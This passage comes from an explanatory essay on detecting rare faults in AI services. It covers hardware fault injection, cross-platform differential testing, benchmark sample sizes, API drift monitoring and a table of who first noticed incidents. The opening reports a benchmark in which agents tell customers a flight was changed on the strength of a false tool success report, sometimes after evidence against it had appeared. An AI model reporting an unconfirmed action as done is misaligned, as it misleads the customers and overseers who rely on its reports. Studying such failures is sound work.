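A failed run can also be hard to interpret. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on simulated airline and shop requests. In one kind of fault, the booking tool reports success without changing the reservation. If the agent then tells the customer that the flight has changed, it has accepted false information, but it has ignored evidence only if it had already seen the unchanged reservation. In 44 of 1,191 runs covering several kinds of fault, the agent relied on the false information and contrary evidence appeared at some point. The evidence appeared before the agent first used that information in 17 of these runs and afterwards in 27.

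Researchers can inject hardware faults too. In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, Huang, Di and Li (2026) flipped one bit at a time in three open language models while the models performed 13 tasks. Averaged over the models, accuracy fell by at most about five percentage points on any task, because later calculations often corrected the error. Faults in the last three or four blocks of a model did more damage, since few calculations remained to correct them.

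*Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (2026) reports injecting faults into the chip's instructions instead. On average, 21.7% of runs were abnormal with one fault and 85.6% with eight. If each fault had an independent 21.7% chance of causing trouble, eight would do so with probability

1 − (1 − 0.217)⁸ ≈ 0.86

The faults therefore seem to cause damage separately. The two studies count different things, since an abnormal run may crash instead of producing a wrong answer. Neither measures how often working chips fail.

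### Differential testing

Differential testing runs the same model on two platforms and compares the outputs. The tester doesn't need to know the right answer or suspect a particular fault. The coding-agent studies that ran tasks with and without a leak used the same idea, but they changed the environment rather than the platform and tested for a specific leak.

Wen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, combined pieces of about 4,000 real models into 100,000 artificial ones and ran them on five kinds of AI hardware. They accepted two outputs, a and b, as equal if

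|a − b| ≤ 0.0005 + 0.0001 × |b|

Of the 87,840 models that ran on every platform, 0.2% gave different results on AMD's hardware than on Nvidia's, as did 0.4% on Intel's, 5.1% on Huawei's and 14.1% on an Apple Mac. Many differences came from faulty operations. On the Mac, a common operation that adds values around the edge of data could overwrite the data itself when the added edge was large. The platforms also differed on operations with no defined result. Dividing a whole number by zero returned 0 on the Mac and the original number plus one on AMD's hardware.

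These percentages don't estimate how often commercial products go wrong, because the models were random combinations with random inputs. The comparison also cannot reveal a fault that all the platforms share. Wen and colleagues tested only the latest software and used one device at a time, so they could not have found faults in communication between chips.

A test can also miss a failure if it accepts too large a difference between outputs. *Optimization-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Compilers* (2025) describes a test that ignores differences up to 0.001, because rounding always causes some. In the earlier example of two nearly tied tokens, rounding changed a probability by 0.0008, which would pass this test even though it could change which token the model produces.

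### Why benchmarks overlook rare faults

Before releasing a new version, developers usually compare its benchmark score with the old version's. Suppose, for illustration, that a model succeeds on 80% of normal requests and 40% of requests affected by a fault. The example uses the shares of requests affected by Anthropic's routing fault, which were 0.8% at its start and 16% at its worst.

At 0.8%, the average success rate falls by

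0.008 × (0.80 − 0.40) = 0.0032

or 0.32 percentage points. The number of trials needed for each version is approximately

n = 2 × 7.85 × p(1 − p) / d²

where p is the normal success rate and d is the drop. The factor 7.85 gives the test an 80% chance of noticing a real drop and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. With p = 0.8 and d = 0.0032, n is about 245,000. Most benchmarks contain a few hundred or a few thousand questions.

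When the affected share is 16%, the drop is 6.4 points, and roughly 600 to 700 trials are enough to detect it. The number of trials needed is inversely proportional to the square of the drop, so a 20 times larger share requires about 400 times fewer trials.

A test for a specific symptom is much cheaper. Another of Anthropic's faults put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, which a healthy system almost never does. Suppose that such a fault affects 0.8% of requests and that one affected answer in ten contains a stray character. The symptom then appears in 0.08% of all answers, and the number of trials for an 80% chance of seeing it at least once is

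ln(0.2) / ln(1 − 0.0008) ≈ 2,000

If every affected answer contained an out-of-place character, 200 trials would be enough to detect the fault. A simple program can look for these characters without knowing the right answers, and Anthropic has added such a check to its release process. But the check finds only that symptom, and misrouted requests got worse answers with no obvious sign of the error. To find them, engineers would have had to think of checking whether short requests were reaching servers meant for long ones.

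### Monitoring from inside and outside

After release, the number of trials is less of an obstacle because a large service handles 245,000 requests quickly, but nobody has graded the answers. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) reviews 136 studies of monitoring, in which a program records a live model's inputs and predictions and raises an alarm if some measure changes. Because the correct answers are often unavailable, many monitors instead look for drift, which is a change in the inputs or predictions. However, a model can get worse without any visible drift.

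Customers can also monitor a service for changes. For *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues sent the letter "x" to 189 commercial model services every hour for more than four months. They asked for one token in reply, along with the probabilities the model gave to its most likely tokens. These probabilities vary slightly from one request to the next, so the researchers compared averages over successive sets of 24 requests. In laboratory tests, their method distinguished deliberately altered models from the originals slightly better than repeated benchmark questions did. Monitoring one service this way would cost $0.14 a year, compared with $332 for the benchmark.

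One study found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with openly available weights, which users might expect to stay the same. None of the providers contacted confirmed a change. The study's method cannot distinguish a new model from a new chip or compiler. It also needs probabilities that only 23% of the services available through one large gateway supplied. *You've Changed* (2025) presents a test that needs only the generated text and can also detect a change in the mix of models behind a service.

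Hourly checks are suited to detecting changes that affect every request. If a fault affects 0.8% of requests, a day's 24 checks have only an 18% chance of encountering it at all, and one odd reply would barely move the average. A fault that was present before the checks began would look normal.

### Complaints, bounties and old records

Users encounter a product under more varied conditions than any test covers, and they can notice failures without being told what to look for. At Microsoft, people rather than monitoring systems reported a large share of the incidents in generative-AI services. But complaints are noisy, and in early August 2025 Anthropic could not distinguish reports of worse answers from the normal variation in feedback. Reports that described specific changes later helped its engineers isolate the faults.

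Outside researchers look for problems that ordinary users would never notice, such as information leaked through message sizes. Some companies encourage them with bug bounties, which pay for reports of faults. The company doesn't need to know about a fault beforehand, but the bounty's rules define which reports earn money, and they usually favour security flaws over slightly worse answers. The public competition on prompt injection was similarly limited, because it gathered evidence only about a kind of attack its organisers had chosen in advance.

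A company can also search old records for signs that it has only recently learned to recognise. Anthropic did this with its security tests, although its first search missed one of the incidents. A search works only if the records contain those signs. The hospital in the invented example could check for the stray brightness setting because old X-ray files store it, but it has no record of who might have watched its network traffic.

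### Who noticed first

The table covers cases from earlier sections for which the published accounts say who noticed the problem, along with Google's quota error.

| Fault | Who noticed first | Time from start to discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Misrouted requests at Anthropic, 2025 | Users | Days, though Anthropic began investigating after about three weeks |
| Faulty start-up step in OpenAI's Codex, 2025 | A user, who traced the cause | 14 weeks |
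| Answers left in SWE-bench Verified's project history | A contributor to its public bug tracker | About a year |
| Email attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot | Outside researchers | Unknown |
| Internet access in Anthropic's security tests, 2026 | Anthropic, after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident | About six months |
| Missing likeliest token at Anthropic | Anthropic's engineers | Unknown; they needed another eight months to find the cause |
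| Wrong quota at Google, 2021 | Nobody before the outage | Several weeks |

Outsiders were the first to notice four of the seven faults in the table. But the table omits faults that engineers caught before release and faults that are still undiscovered, so it doesn't show how well companies' own tests work or how long a typical fault stays hidden.

### Searching for an unknown channel

Some specialists doubt that anyone can search for a channel nobody has thought of. Much of the argument appears in *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Kroll and Berzins, 2022), a report for the US Navy. A real environment has an unbounded set of possible events, so no dataset can cover them all, and the assumptions behind a proof may stop being true. Thompson's evolved circuit illustrates the difficulty, because it depended on logic cells with no wired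 path to its output.

One reply is that engineers can list their assumptions and test them one by one. Many are already written down. *Revealing Compiler-Platform Interaction Issues in Deep Learning Pipelines through Cross-Layer Constraints* (2026) reports that compiler documentation, compiler source code and hardware specifications contain constraints that engineers can extract but that existing tests mostly overlook. Anthropic's trouble with number formats supports this reply because it came from a named compiler setting. An engineer working through a list of such settings could have run the same prompts with that setting on and off.

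Testing assumptions one at a time is much less likely to catch failures that occur only when several conditions combine. Anthropic's approximate search for the most likely tokens, for example, failed only under certain combinations of conditions. An engineer can change each of 20 on/off conditions separately in 20 tests, but there are 190 pairs of conditions and 2²⁰, or about a million, possible combinations of settings for all 20.

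Google writes that STPA can discover "unknown unknowns", and slides from a USENIX conference (2025) describe its output as a comprehensive list of the ways a system can have a loss. The method does prompt analysts to consider failures they had not thought of, as the example of the late permission suggests. But the list is comprehensive only for the controllers, commands and feedback in the diagram. If an analyst draws a voice assistant's microphone only as a source of speech, the list will omit failures caused by light reaching the microphone.

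Testers can find a cause they did not suspect by looking for its effects. Wen and colleagues did not suspect the Mac's edge-adding operation until their outputs disagreed. Engineers can likewise run a system on another chip, under heavier load or at a different temperature and see whether its answers change, without a theory of what might change them. This works only for channels that affect the answers, so it misses those that only leak information, such as message sizes.
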